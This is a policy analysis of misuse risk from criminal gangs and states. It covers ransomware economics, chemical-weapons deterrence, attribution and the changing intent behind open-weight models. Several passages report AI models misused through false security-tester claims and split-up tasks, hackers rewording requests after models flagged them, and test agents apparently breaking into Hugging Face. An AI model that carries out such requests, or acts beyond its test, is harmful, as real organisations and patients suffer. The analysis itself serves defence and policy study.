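Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays for a key. Krebs on Security (2021), a news site about computer crime, describes DarkSide, a gang that appeared on Russian-language forums in August 2020 and let affiliates use its software. DarkSide charged victims once for the key and again for a promise to destroy the data it had stolen. Victims can't force the gang to hand over the key or destroy the data, so they will pay only if they believe it usually keeps its word. DarkSide advertised this trust to affiliates as its great strength, claiming that its targets paid quickly because they knew they would get the key.

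In January 2021 the gang demanded $30 million from an American company with $15 billion in annual revenue. The company offered $2.25 million. The gang came down to $28.75 million and threatened to raise the price to $60 million within eight hours. After another round they settled on $11 million, and the gang promised not to attack the company again or help anyone else do so. A gang that bargains like this has good reason not to ruin its victim, since a bankrupt company can't pay.

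A criminal group that wants money still has reason to hurt the victim enough to get a larger ransom. DarkSide arranged threatening phone calls, offered to flood victims' websites with traffic, and invited investors to bet against a victim's shares before it published the stolen data.

DarkSide also forbade its affiliates to attack health care, schools, funeral services, public bodies and charities. Decency may have played a part, but such victims also tend to have less money and attract more police attention. Other gangs had no such rule, or ignored it. The security company Emsisoft counted almost 2,400 governments, health care facilities and schools in the United States hit by ransomware in 2020.

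### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 DarkSide's ransomware infected systems at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies roughly 45% of the liquid fuel on the American East Coast, according to Threatpost. The company shut down about 5,500 miles of pipe, and drivers across the south-east queued for petrol. Fortune (2021) reported that Colonial had taken some systems offline itself to contain the attack, so the shortage came partly from a decision the gang didn't make and probably hadn't predicted.

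Analysts at the security company Flashpoint thought the attackers had picked Colonial because it could afford a large ransom. DarkSide published a statement to the same effect: "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society." It promised that from then on it would check each company its partners wanted to attack.

Such a statement is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of what the gang wanted. The aftermath is stronger evidence. Colonial paid about $4.4 million, but within about a week DarkSide announced that it had lost control of its servers and was closing under American pressure. In June the US Justice Department recovered most of the bitcoin. An attacker who wanted chaos would have considered the pipeline shutdown a success, but it led to the loss of DarkSide's business.

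The gang's wish to avoid trouble didn't help the drivers, because the gang didn't understand what it was attacking. Something similar had happened in Germany the previous September, when criminals locked the systems of Düsseldorf's university hospital, apparently while trying to extort the university. When the police told them they had hit a hospital, they dropped the demand and handed over the decryption key. By then an ambulance had taken a seriously ill woman to another city, and she died. Prosecutors could not prove that the delay had killed her.

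### Harm as a side effect

In February 2024 an affiliate of the ALPHV gang broke into Change Healthcare, which processes bills and prescriptions for much of the American health system. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance and hospitals could not send bills, in many cases for weeks. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of nearly 1,000 hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care.

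The FBI has linked many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers to DarkSide, and ALPHV, like DarkSide, told its affiliates to leave hospitals alone. In December 2023 the FBI seized some of ALPHV's websites, and the gang retaliated by lifting the ban. Two months later, American officials said health care had since become its most common target. Police pressure, which had made DarkSide more cautious, seems to have made ALPHV less so.

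The gang's reputation didn't protect the victim either, because a gang has reason to keep its promises only while it plans to keep operating. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million. ALPHV kept the money, cheated its affiliate and disappeared, and a second gang then demanded payment for the same data.

UnitedHealth put the cost of the attack in 2024 at about $3 billion, so the ransom was less than 1% of the damage. The main flaw in the argument that profit limits harm is that greed limits only what a criminal tries to take. He doesn't pay for the rest of the damage, so he has little reason to keep it small.

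The damage can include deaths. Researchers at the University of Minnesota studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Normally about 3 in 100 of these patients die in hospital. The researchers estimated that this rose to about 4 in 100 among patients already in hospital when an attack began, and that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients. Even the lower figure is twice the number of people Aum killed with sarin. The study's figures are statistical estimates, so nobody can say which patients would have lived. They also leave out patients without Medicare and hospitals outside the United States.

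### Where the ratings put them

RAND puts criminal gangs in the third of its five capability tiers, which is reasonable for their skill and budgets. Their place in a capability–intent matrix depends on which harm the intent scale measures. Cyber Prep rates how badly an attacker wants to damage or exploit an organisation, and gives hackers who extort large companies 4 out of 5 for intent. A scale that measures how much an attacker wants to kill large numbers of people would give the same hackers close to zero, and Singer's formula would then rate them as almost no threat. A developer worried mainly about biological weapons might sensibly choose the second scale, but would then be ignoring the people most likely to misuse its model.

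Neither rating method accounts for the number of attacks. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI, including about $6.6 billion to investment fraud. Many of these frauds need little more than a convincing website and patient lying, so the perpetrators would rank low on both technical skill and intent to kill. The losses are large because there are so many frauds. Capturing this requires an estimate that multiplies the number of attempts by the success rate and the harm per success.

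Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored attackers differently. They rated 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, scoring each from 0 to 100 by adding up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They rejected multiplication because one missing factor would make the whole score zero. They give the example of a beginner who accidentally produces a working self-spreading attack. He means no harm, so multiplying would give him a zero, but Anthropic would certainly want to know about him. The drawback of adding is that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

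Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. This is limited evidence against ranking attackers by skill, because Anthropic assigned the scores itself and the sample contains only people it had caught and knew enough about to classify, which may leave out the most skilful.

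### Which models criminals use

One criminal's campaign shows how AI can weaken the restraints a gang's business imposes. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), he used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. He may have attacked at least 17 of them in a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. DarkSide's rules would have barred attacks on most of these.

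He told the tool he was an authorised security tester. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped him steal passwords and move through networks, and sorted the stolen records. It then analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. It also drew up plans to sell the data to other criminals and blackmail people named in it. Anthropic thinks one operator with such help can do the work of a criminal team. He also has no affiliates to satisfy and no well-known name to protect.

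A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described several groups that it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One breach went from first entry to mass theft in hours. Another attacker broke into a single software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The groups also stole AI access keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations at the owner's expense.

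Anthropic concluded that state hackers and criminals now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. If so, capability tiers will become less useful, because they would group together attackers who want very different things. However, Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and ordinary criminals may not have caught up with states as much as the criminals in those cases did.

Criminals want the best closed models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, partly hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. In the cases Anthropic described, it found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying, and the criminals had used its weaker models.

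Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who were planning a mass attack through a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. Google was highly confident that they had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, partly because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not think they had used its own model, Gemini, and didn't name another.

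Criminals' claims about their models are unreliable. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) described a criminal service called Xanthorox as a custom hacking model that ran on private machines. Google later found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell closed models, and they see mainly what their own customers do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Criminals' preference for closed models may therefore be weaker than it appears.

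A different kind of evidence points the same way. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes how the security firm OALABS obtained the working files of a hacker, a young man in Addis Ababa. He had used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies, often giving only vague instructions. The models flagged ten rule violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and continued. Since the closed models hindered him so little, he had little reason to switch to an open one.

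Uren argues that an open model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same work. That is plausible given how far open models have come, but he didn't test it. He also thinks safeguards can't reliably separate hackers from honest security testers, since both ask for the same things and differ only in intent.

### The cost of an attack

Open models are often much cheaper to run. In its July 2026 comparison, AISI calculated the cost of the same hacking tasks on open models and on closed models of roughly similar ability. Providers charge by the *token*, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes.

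| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| A 100-million-token attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| A short task that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| A short task that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

DeepSeek's model was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but the comparison covers only tasks that both models solved every time, which are probably the easier ones. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model cost the least but didn't get as far as Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

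These savings hardly matter to a gang that extorts large companies. A hundred attempts at $85 each would cost $8,500, while the security company Coveware put the average ransom in the third quarter of 2020 at $233,817. A gang with stolen keys pays nothing. The more important advantage of an open model for such a gang is that no company can close the gang's account.

The cost of an attack matters much more when the victims are small. Suppose an attack costs $1,000, mostly in a hacker's time, and one in fifty succeeds. The hacker needs an average ransom of $50,000 to break even, so a small dental practice isn't worth attacking. If AI does most of the work and the cost falls to $20, he breaks even at $1,000, and the practice becomes a worthwhile target. Anthropic makes the same point about its 2026 cases, saying that AI cuts the cost of an attack but leaves the payoff largely unchanged, so targets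 that were once not worth the trouble become profitable. Total losses can therefore rise even if hackers become no greedier or more skilled.

### Buyers with other aims

Even a criminal who would never lock a hospital's computers may sell the means to someone who would. Criminals trade passwords, stolen data and software, and a buyer may want to spy on the victim or shut it down rather than make money. In 2024 Microsoft reported that a Russian state group had used a criminal network of infected computers to reach Ukrainian military devices. Microsoft couldn't tell whether the group had paid for the access or taken it.

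AI has added to what criminals can buy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) mentions a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. In the 2026 cases, thieves sold stolen AI keys to other attackers through brokers. The security company Sophos found many tools advertised as powered by AI on criminal forums in 2026, though it hadn't checked whether they worked as claimed. One seller offered cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model and stole their passwords.

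Sellers have some reason to be careful about their customers. Uren cites the security company Proofpoint, which found that police operations had spread distrust among criminals and led some brokers to tighten rules on who could buy. The effect may not last, since a criminal service called Bumblebee, which police disrupted in May 2024, was back by October.

A scammer who strips the safeguards from an open model to write better scam emails, and then posts the copy online, can't stop an extremist from downloading it. He has less control than a broker selling a stolen password, who can refuse a buyer who frightens him.

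## States that hold back from using their weapons

The states at the top of RAND's scale could kill far more people than any sect or gang, yet they have seldom used the chemical and biological weapons they made. A strong government can keep its worst weapons under guard for decades, and an enemy can retaliate against its cities and armies if it uses them. Governments that have used chemical or biological weapons have usually chosen victims who could not hit back, or methods they thought they could deny using.

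### Gas in the Second World War

The main European powers all had poison gas, and in 1939 many people expected them to use it, as they had in the First World War. Britain had given out about 38 million gas masks. Germany later made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent much deadlier than anything the Allies had. Yet no army used gas on a large scale on a European battlefield during the Second World War.

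The usual explanation is fear of retaliation. In May 1942 Churchill announced that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Russians, and Roosevelt made a similar threat the next year. Germany's leaders also overestimated the Allies' chemical weapons. By most accounts, a chemical industry executive told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, but they had none. Britain feared retaliation as well. In July 1944, with flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his advisers to study "in cold blood" whether to gas Germany. They advised against it, partly because the Germans would respond with gas.

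They also thought gas would slow down the armies that had just landed in Normandy, which suggests that states held back partly because gas had limited military use. Gas drifts with the wind and poisons ground that the attacker wants to cross. Soldiers on both sides had masks, and the German army relied on horses, which are hard to protect. Both explanations are probably partly right. But neither uselessness nor moral horror can explain why the same governments used gas on people who could not retaliate. Germany murdered well over a million people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers. Japan used gas many times against Chinese troops, who had few masks and no gas of their own, but hardly ever against Americans.

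### Why Iraq held back in 1991

When an American-led coalition prepared to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Iraq had large stocks of chemical shells and bombs. It had also loaded 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents. Iraq then fired more than 80 missiles at Israel and its own Gulf neighbours, all carrying ordinary explosives.

People still disagree about why Iraq did not use its chemical and biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. In a letter that January, President Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used them, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or supported terrorism. In 1995 Tariq Aziz, who had been foreign minister, told the UN's chief weapons inspector that Iraq had understood this as a nuclear threat. If so, it was a bluff, since Bush had already decided not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons, according to the memoirs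 of James Baker, his Secretary of State. Baker wrote that he had deliberately left Aziz guessing.

The letter also warned against destroying the oil fields, but Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire, so the same threat seems to have worked for one act and failed for another. Aziz also had a reason to prefer the nuclear explanation, since it was less embarrassing than admitting that the weapons might not have worked. Weeks of bombing had broken up Iraq's supply lines, the coalition's soldiers had protective suits, and the ground war lasted only 100 hours.

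A third explanation is that Saddam was saving the weapons. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that commanders had authority to fire the chemical and biological warheads if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. He might well have used them if the coalition had marched on the capital, but it stopped far short. If this is right, the threat to his rule would have stopped deterring him once the coalition acted on it.

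### Victims who could not reply

Saddam had shown no such caution with Iran. Between 1983 and 1988, Iraqi forces injured or killed tens of thousands of Iranians with mustard gas and nerve agents. Iran had little or no means of retaliating in kind, and for much of that time Iraq feared losing the war. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed several thousand people. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, strong evidence indicates that Egypt used phosgene and mustard gas in Yemen's civil war between 1963 and 1967.

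On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government counted more than 1,400 dead, though other counts were lower. A year earlier, President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line. But the Syrian government was fighting for its survival, and nobody had punished it for smaller attacks that spring.

In the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018, Russia tried to kill one man and then denied it, which fell short of going to war with Britain, a nuclear power. British prosecutors say that Russian military intelligence officers put a nerve agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. Skripal, his daughter and a policeman were poisoned but survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with any of them, died that July after her partner found the perfume bottle the officers had used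 to carry the poison. A public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation.

Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, despite a treaty against them and a general view that they have little military use (Erath, 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*). In 2022 the US State Department found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had not complied with the treaty (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*).

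### From attack to punishment

According to Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception*, deterring somebody means convincing him that the punishment he can expect outweighs what he would gain. The expected punishment depends on how severe and how likely the attacker believes it would be. If nobody admits to an attack, the likelihood of punishment depends on whether somebody detects the attack, traces it to a culprit (*attribution*), convinces others, and then acts.

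expected punishment = cost of punishment × chance of detection × chance of tracing × chance of convincing others × chance that somebody then punishes

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose a ruler values an attack at 20 and would lose 100 if punished. If he puts the four chances at 90%, 80%, 70% and 50%, he expects to lose about 25 from punishment, so he holds back. If attacks become harder to trace and the second figure drops to 60%, he expects to lose about 19, so he attacks.

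In open war between two armies, the first three steps hardly matter, because soldiers under gas attack know who is responsible and can retaliate without anyone else's agreement. This is probably one reason the threats of the 1940s worked. The steps matter much more when the victim has to persuade someone else to act.

| Attack | Detecting | Tracing | Convincing others | Punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
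| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | UN experts confirmed the use of gas in 1984 | Easy, in a war with two sides | The Security Council did not name Iraq until 1986, and American officials suggested Iran shared the blame for Halabja | Almost nothing |
| Syria, August 2013 | UN inspectors were already in Damascus | Rockets and flight paths pointed to the government | Russia blamed the rebels, and the inspectors had no mandate to name a culprit | No military strike, but Syria agreed to give up its stocks |
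| Salisbury, March 2018 | Government scientists identified the poison within days | Police followed the suspects through camera footage and travel records | Most of Britain's allies agreed, while Russia denied it | More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian officials |

A punishment also has to hurt the other side to deter it. Jervis describes how Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops to Cuba if the two sides in a conflict there raided American property. Both sides thought intervention would help them, so they started raiding. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* makes it a formal condition of deterrence that carrying out the threat would leave the other side worse off than it is now. A ruler who is about to lose power anyway has less to lose, which is why desperate governments are harder to deter than comfortable ones.

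A threat can fail even when carrying it out would hurt its target. In one of Zagare's games, a challenger decides whether to make a demand, the defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger decides whether to fight on. Both would suffer in a fight, but the challenger would rather fight than back down, the defender would rather give way than fight, and each knows this. So the challenger makes the demand and gets what it wants. The events of 2013 looked rather like this at first. British MPs voted against a strike on Syria, and Obama asked Congress for approval he seemed unlikely to get. Syria then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under a deal between Russia and the United States, so the threat had some effect. That effect didn't last, since Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

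### Who has biological weapons now

The U.S. State Department (2025) judged that in 2024 Russia and North Korea both had offensive biological weapons programmes that broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It called Russia's programme "highly capable" and said Russia could produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes. North Korea can make bacteria, viruses and toxins usable as weapons, and can probably deliver them with sprayers or poison pens.

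The State Department's findings on Iran and China are less definite. It thinks Iran still intends to research biological weapons and could turn legitimate work to that purpose if its leaders asked, but the department doesn't know whether they have given instructions to keep that option open. China had a biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and has not shown that it eliminated the programme. Its military medical institutes do toxin research that worries US officials.

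The State Department's findings combine capability and intent, because it defines a biological warfare programme as one that leaders have approved and that aims to acquire agents for use or potential use as weapons. Equipment alone can't show that such a programme exists, since a vaccine laboratory may have much the same equipment as a weapons laboratory. In 2019, American officials said only that they could not conclude that Russia had ended the programme it inherited, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By 2021 they had found that Russia "maintains" one, in a passage that the U.S. Congress quoted in a bill. Russia may have done more in between, or the Americans may have learned more about what it was already doing. The finding is one government's judgement, and American agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002.

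Having a biological weapons programme does not mean a state will use it. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus think fears of a biological arms race are overstated, according to a summary of their article by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. States have struggled to find good military uses for germs, and being associated with them is politically damaging. Cross and Carus expect a few persistent offenders, not a general rush to build these weapons.

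Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, similarly argues that germs are easy to make, hard to use and as likely to infect the attacker as anyone else. He claims that they have been used only in a salad bar and a subway car, but the Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War.

### AI and the detection of attacks

Lewis thinks AI makes biological weapons easier to design but doesn't change the reasons for not using them. One reason is that the weapons could harm the attacker's own side, and he may be right that AI doesn't change this, unless it also makes the weapons easier to control. Another is the chance of getting caught, which AI could change.

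Biological attacks are the hardest to detect, because they can look like natural outbreaks. The salad bar Lewis mentions was one of ten in an Oregon town where members of a religious commune spread salmonella in 1984, making 751 people ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The attack was discovered a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers.

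The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. In September 2025 President Trump called for one based on AI, and DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told senators that his department wanted it "in the very near term". AI might well spot odd patterns in disease reports or equipment purchases. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* welcomes the idea but warns that a cheat could use the same algorithms to evade the system. It is unclear whether AI would help inspectors or cheats more, but inspectors have the harder job because they must also avoid accusing honest laboratories.

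### When a developer has the records

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign run through accounts on its own service, which it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers had aimed Claude Code at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. They got the model to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. In the ten days after noticing the campaign, Anthropic worked out its extent, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims.

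Anthropic could see many of the targets at once, along with the hackers' instructions, while each victim could see only its own network. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and timing of the requests, which at peak came several times a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next step. The records also showed Claude's mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

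Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it did not explain what pointed to China. The company's account records may have helped, though a careful state would have disguised who was paying and from where. Investigators often recognise a group by the code it reuses, but this one relied mostly on open-source testing tools that anyone can download.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the value of a developer's records even more clearly. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report that August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It could reconstruct how they had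 worked together from the tens of thousands of messages and files they had left.

No government, and apparently no person, decided to attack Hugging Face. An investigator who had only the victim's side might still reasonably have suspected a government, because several hundred attackers were coordinating. The investigators would have had a much harder job if the agents' owner had kept quiet. Threats of punishment can make a company more careful with its agents, but they can't deter an attack that nobody chose to make.

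### When nobody has the records

Someone who runs an open model on his own machines leaves its developer no accounts, payments or requests to examine. Investigators still have several kinds of evidence:

- Victims' logs show the methods, timing and speed of an attack. They may reveal that the attacker used AI, or even which model, but anyone could have downloaded it.
- Hackers usually route attacks through rented or hijacked servers, whose owners may have records that police can obtain. If an attacker rents the computers that run the model, the rental company may know who paid, even if it can't read the requests.
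- The choice of targets and of what to steal says something about motive, because a gang rarely wants a ministry's diplomatic files.
- Spies, intercepted messages and defectors can expose an operation whatever software it used, and so can carelessness, as with the Addis Ababa hacker whose working files came into a security firm's hands.

Physical attacks leave other traces, such as samples of the agent, purchases and travel. Police solved much of the Salisbury case with camera footage and airline records, which would have worked just as well if the poisoners had used an AI model to plan their trip. But this evidence can take a long time to assemble. The FBI needed almost seven years to settle on a suspect for the anthrax letters of 2001, and scientists later advised that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

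The biggest loss is probably early warning. Anthropic interrupted the hackers during their attack, whereas logs and seized servers mostly help investigators afterwards. Slower tracing may matter less than it seems for a state that fears punishment, because a victim can still retaliate years later. But a government under immediate threat may not care about retaliation that far off.

### Persuading others and acting

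Like governments, companies that accuse a foreign state have to persuade people who can't see their secrets. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign included none of the technical details, such as internet addresses, that outside investigators could have checked. Outsiders therefore had to trust the company, though it could fairly argue that publishing those details would help hackers hide next time.

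AI may make persuasion even harder by making false evidence easier to produce. Hackers planted false clues before they had AI. The software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that pointed to North Korean hackers, but the American and British governments later blamed Russia. A model can write plausible comments in another country's language or imitate another group's habits in minutes. Guilty states can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake more easily once people know how convincing fakes can be.

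AI changes punishment, the last step, the least, because punishment depends mainly on power and the will to use it. A workshop report from CGSR (2026) concludes that the Biological Weapons Convention has proved incapable of dealing with suspicions about its most powerful members. The process can also be slow. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in prison in February 2024, and European governments announced two years later, at the Munich Security Conference, that his killers had used epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart frogs (Giordano, 2026, *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*). Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that the United States accepted the finding as credible, which may oblige it under a 1991 law to make its own determination within 60 days and impose sanctions. Russia was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine, so a few more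 would do little to deter it.

### Which states gain from open weights

The United States and China gain least from a new open model, because their own developers can build one as good or better. China's companies also publish many of the leading open models. A leading state may still gain secrecy, since it can run an open model without the developer seeing how it is used. The group Anthropic caught was using Claude even though China has capable models of its own, presumably because Claude was better at the job. Once an open model is good enough, a group like that has a strong reason to switch.

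States with hostile aims, some scientific skill and no leading AI developers, such as North Korea and Iran, have more to gain from open models, though they may lack equipment rather than software. The State Department thinks China can probably use publicly available AI tools for work related to biological weapons, but probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. If that is true of China, poorer countries probably need the equipment even more. Friendly states without big AI companies also gain. Estonia, for example, could run an open model to defend its networks without depending on a foreign supplier.

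These states would still have reasons not to start an epidemic, because their rulers want to survive and their own people could catch the disease. They have much weaker reasons to avoid hacking, theft and the murder of individuals. In 2017 Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died after two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. American officials blamed North Korea and added sanctions to the many it already faced. Giving these states extra capability seems more likely to lead to more attacks of this size than to a catastrophe, at least while their rulers feel secure.

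A developer that considers only the strongest state when deciding whether to release a model is considering the attacker that gains the least ability from the weights and has the most to lose from a catastrophe. That state is the right one to consider when protecting a closed model from theft, because governments spy on each other constantly and seldom face serious consequences. Anthropic's test of whether a credible governance regime binds an attacker could therefore give different results for the same government, depending on whether the harm is an epidemic or a stolen file.

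## Changing intentions and weights that cannot be recalled

Estonia could run an open model to defend its networks, and would still have it if a hostile government came to power there. A rating of intent describes what somebody wants on the day an analyst makes it. A company that sells access can revise its ratings as customers change, but a company that publishes the weights needs its rating to stay true for as long as the model is useful to an attacker, which could be a few months or many years.

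### Twenty actors over ten years

Suppose a state could do serious harm with a model but doesn't want to, and there is a 2% chance each year that it turns hostile. The chance that it stays unwilling for ten years is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance that it turns hostile within that time is about 18%.

Suppose there are twenty such states or groups, each with a 2% chance of turning hostile in any year. The chance that none of them turns hostile over ten years is 0.98^(20 × 10), or about 2%, so there is about a 98% chance that at least one does.

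| Period the rating has to cover | Chance that one actor turns | Chance that at least one of twenty turns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 18% |
| 1 year | 2% | 33% |
| 3 years | 6% | 70% |
| 10 years | 18% | 98% |

The 2% is only an illustration, but Miller's study provides a real figure for comparison. Of 35 judgements that analysts in the 1960s were certain about, mostly covering ten-year periods, 3 were wrong. If each of twenty actors had the same chance of proving the analysts wrong, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 83%. Seeking a bomb is different from turning hostile, but experts had studied these governments closely.

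The table assumes that the actors turn independently, which is often false because a war or a new ideology can turn several governments at once. If all twenty always moved together, the chance that any of them turned within ten years would be only 18%, but then all twenty would turn. If half of each actor's risk came from a shared shock and half from its own affairs, the chance would be about 88%. The average number that turn is between three and four out of twenty in both cases, as it is when the actors are independent. Shared causes therefore make it less likely that any actor turns, but more likely that many turn together.

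Uncertainty about the 2% has a similar effect. Suppose the true yearly figure is equally likely to be 0.2% for everybody or 3.8% for everybody. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of the twenty turns within ten years falls to about 66%, because the whole group may be very unlikely to turn.

An actor that turns hostile may still never attack. If one in twenty of those that turned hostile went on to attack with the model, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 17%. Some hostile actors will also become friendlier, but that doesn't help a developer that published its model because every capable actor seemed unwilling to attack, since those actors' intentions can only get worse.

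This arithmetic suits states and large organisations because an analyst can list them. Small groups can change quickly, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it went from running a yoga school to attempting mass poisoning in about six years. Among millions of individuals, some are always turning towards violence and others away from it, so the hostile share may stay fairly steady even as its members change. A developer can plan around a steady share if it doesn't assume the share is zero.

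### The Shah's fighters

Governments have learned that the weapons they sell can outlast an alliance. In 1972 President Nixon offered Iran, then a close ally, the latest American military technology. According to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*, Iran eventually ordered 80 F-14 fighters, 714 long-range missiles, and enough spare parts and engines for ten years. The first aircraft arrived in January 1976.

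An analyst who rates a state's intent is judging both what its rulers want and how long they will last, and knowing the rulers well may not help with the second judgement. The Shah of Iran stayed friendly to the United States until he fled in January 1979, as the Americans expected, but they thought he would rule for longer. Lim, in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*, quotes a CIA assessment from August 1978 that Iran was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation. A month later the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah was likely to stay in power for the next ten years. The CIA's analysis centre had only four full-time Iran specialists, and American intelligence officers in the country had little contact with anyone outside the court.

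By then the United States had delivered 79 of the 80 fighters. Iddon's *The Saudi F-14* describes several attempts to get them out of Iran. Saudi Arabia suggested buying them and Egypt offered to house them, but Washington refused both. In March 1979 the new Iranian government offered to sell the whole fleet back. The Americans would not match the price the Shah had paid, and proposed either an inspection to set a fair price or a trade for spare parts. The talks ended when Iranian students seized the American embassy that November. The attempts failed even though the aircraft's location was known and their owner had been willing to sell.

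The United States kept some hold over the fighters because it could refuse to sell spare parts. In 1984 the CIA estimated that Iran had 70 left but that only 10 to 15 were working. Iranian mechanics stripped some aircraft to repair others and bought parts on the black market. The aviation historian Tom Cooper estimated that ten still worked before the war of 2026. That March, fifty years after the first fighters arrived, satellite photographs showed at least eight wrecks at Isfahan following Israeli air strikes, though Cooper thinks some were wooden decoys.

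Iran used its F-14s mainly to defend itself against Iraq, so the sale did less harm to the United States than many had feared. But a similar change in intentions would be more dangerous with an open model. Iran needed spare parts for its F-14s and could not build more of them, whereas model weights need no parts and anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing.

### Missiles for the Afghans

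The United States took a different kind of risk with the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. Schroeder, in *Global efforts to control MANPADS*, notes that the United States refused to supply Stingers to Jordan and Saudi Arabia because terrorists might get hold of them. Yet the CIA gave hundreds to Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army. In the short run, it had judged the rebels' intent correctly. By the time Soviet forces left in 1989, observers credited Stingers with bringing down nearly 270 aircraft.

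After the war, the United States tried to buy back the Stinger missiles it had given the Afghan rebels. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993) reported that it had supplied about 1,000, which had cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, and that the rebels might have fired up to 250. The CIA first received $10 million for the buyback, which was too little, and in July 1993 it asked for $55 million. By then a Stinger cost more than $100,000 on the black market, and other buyers were outbidding American agents. At that price, 750 missiles would have cost at least $75 million. Many commanders also did not want to sell, because owning a Stinger gave them status.

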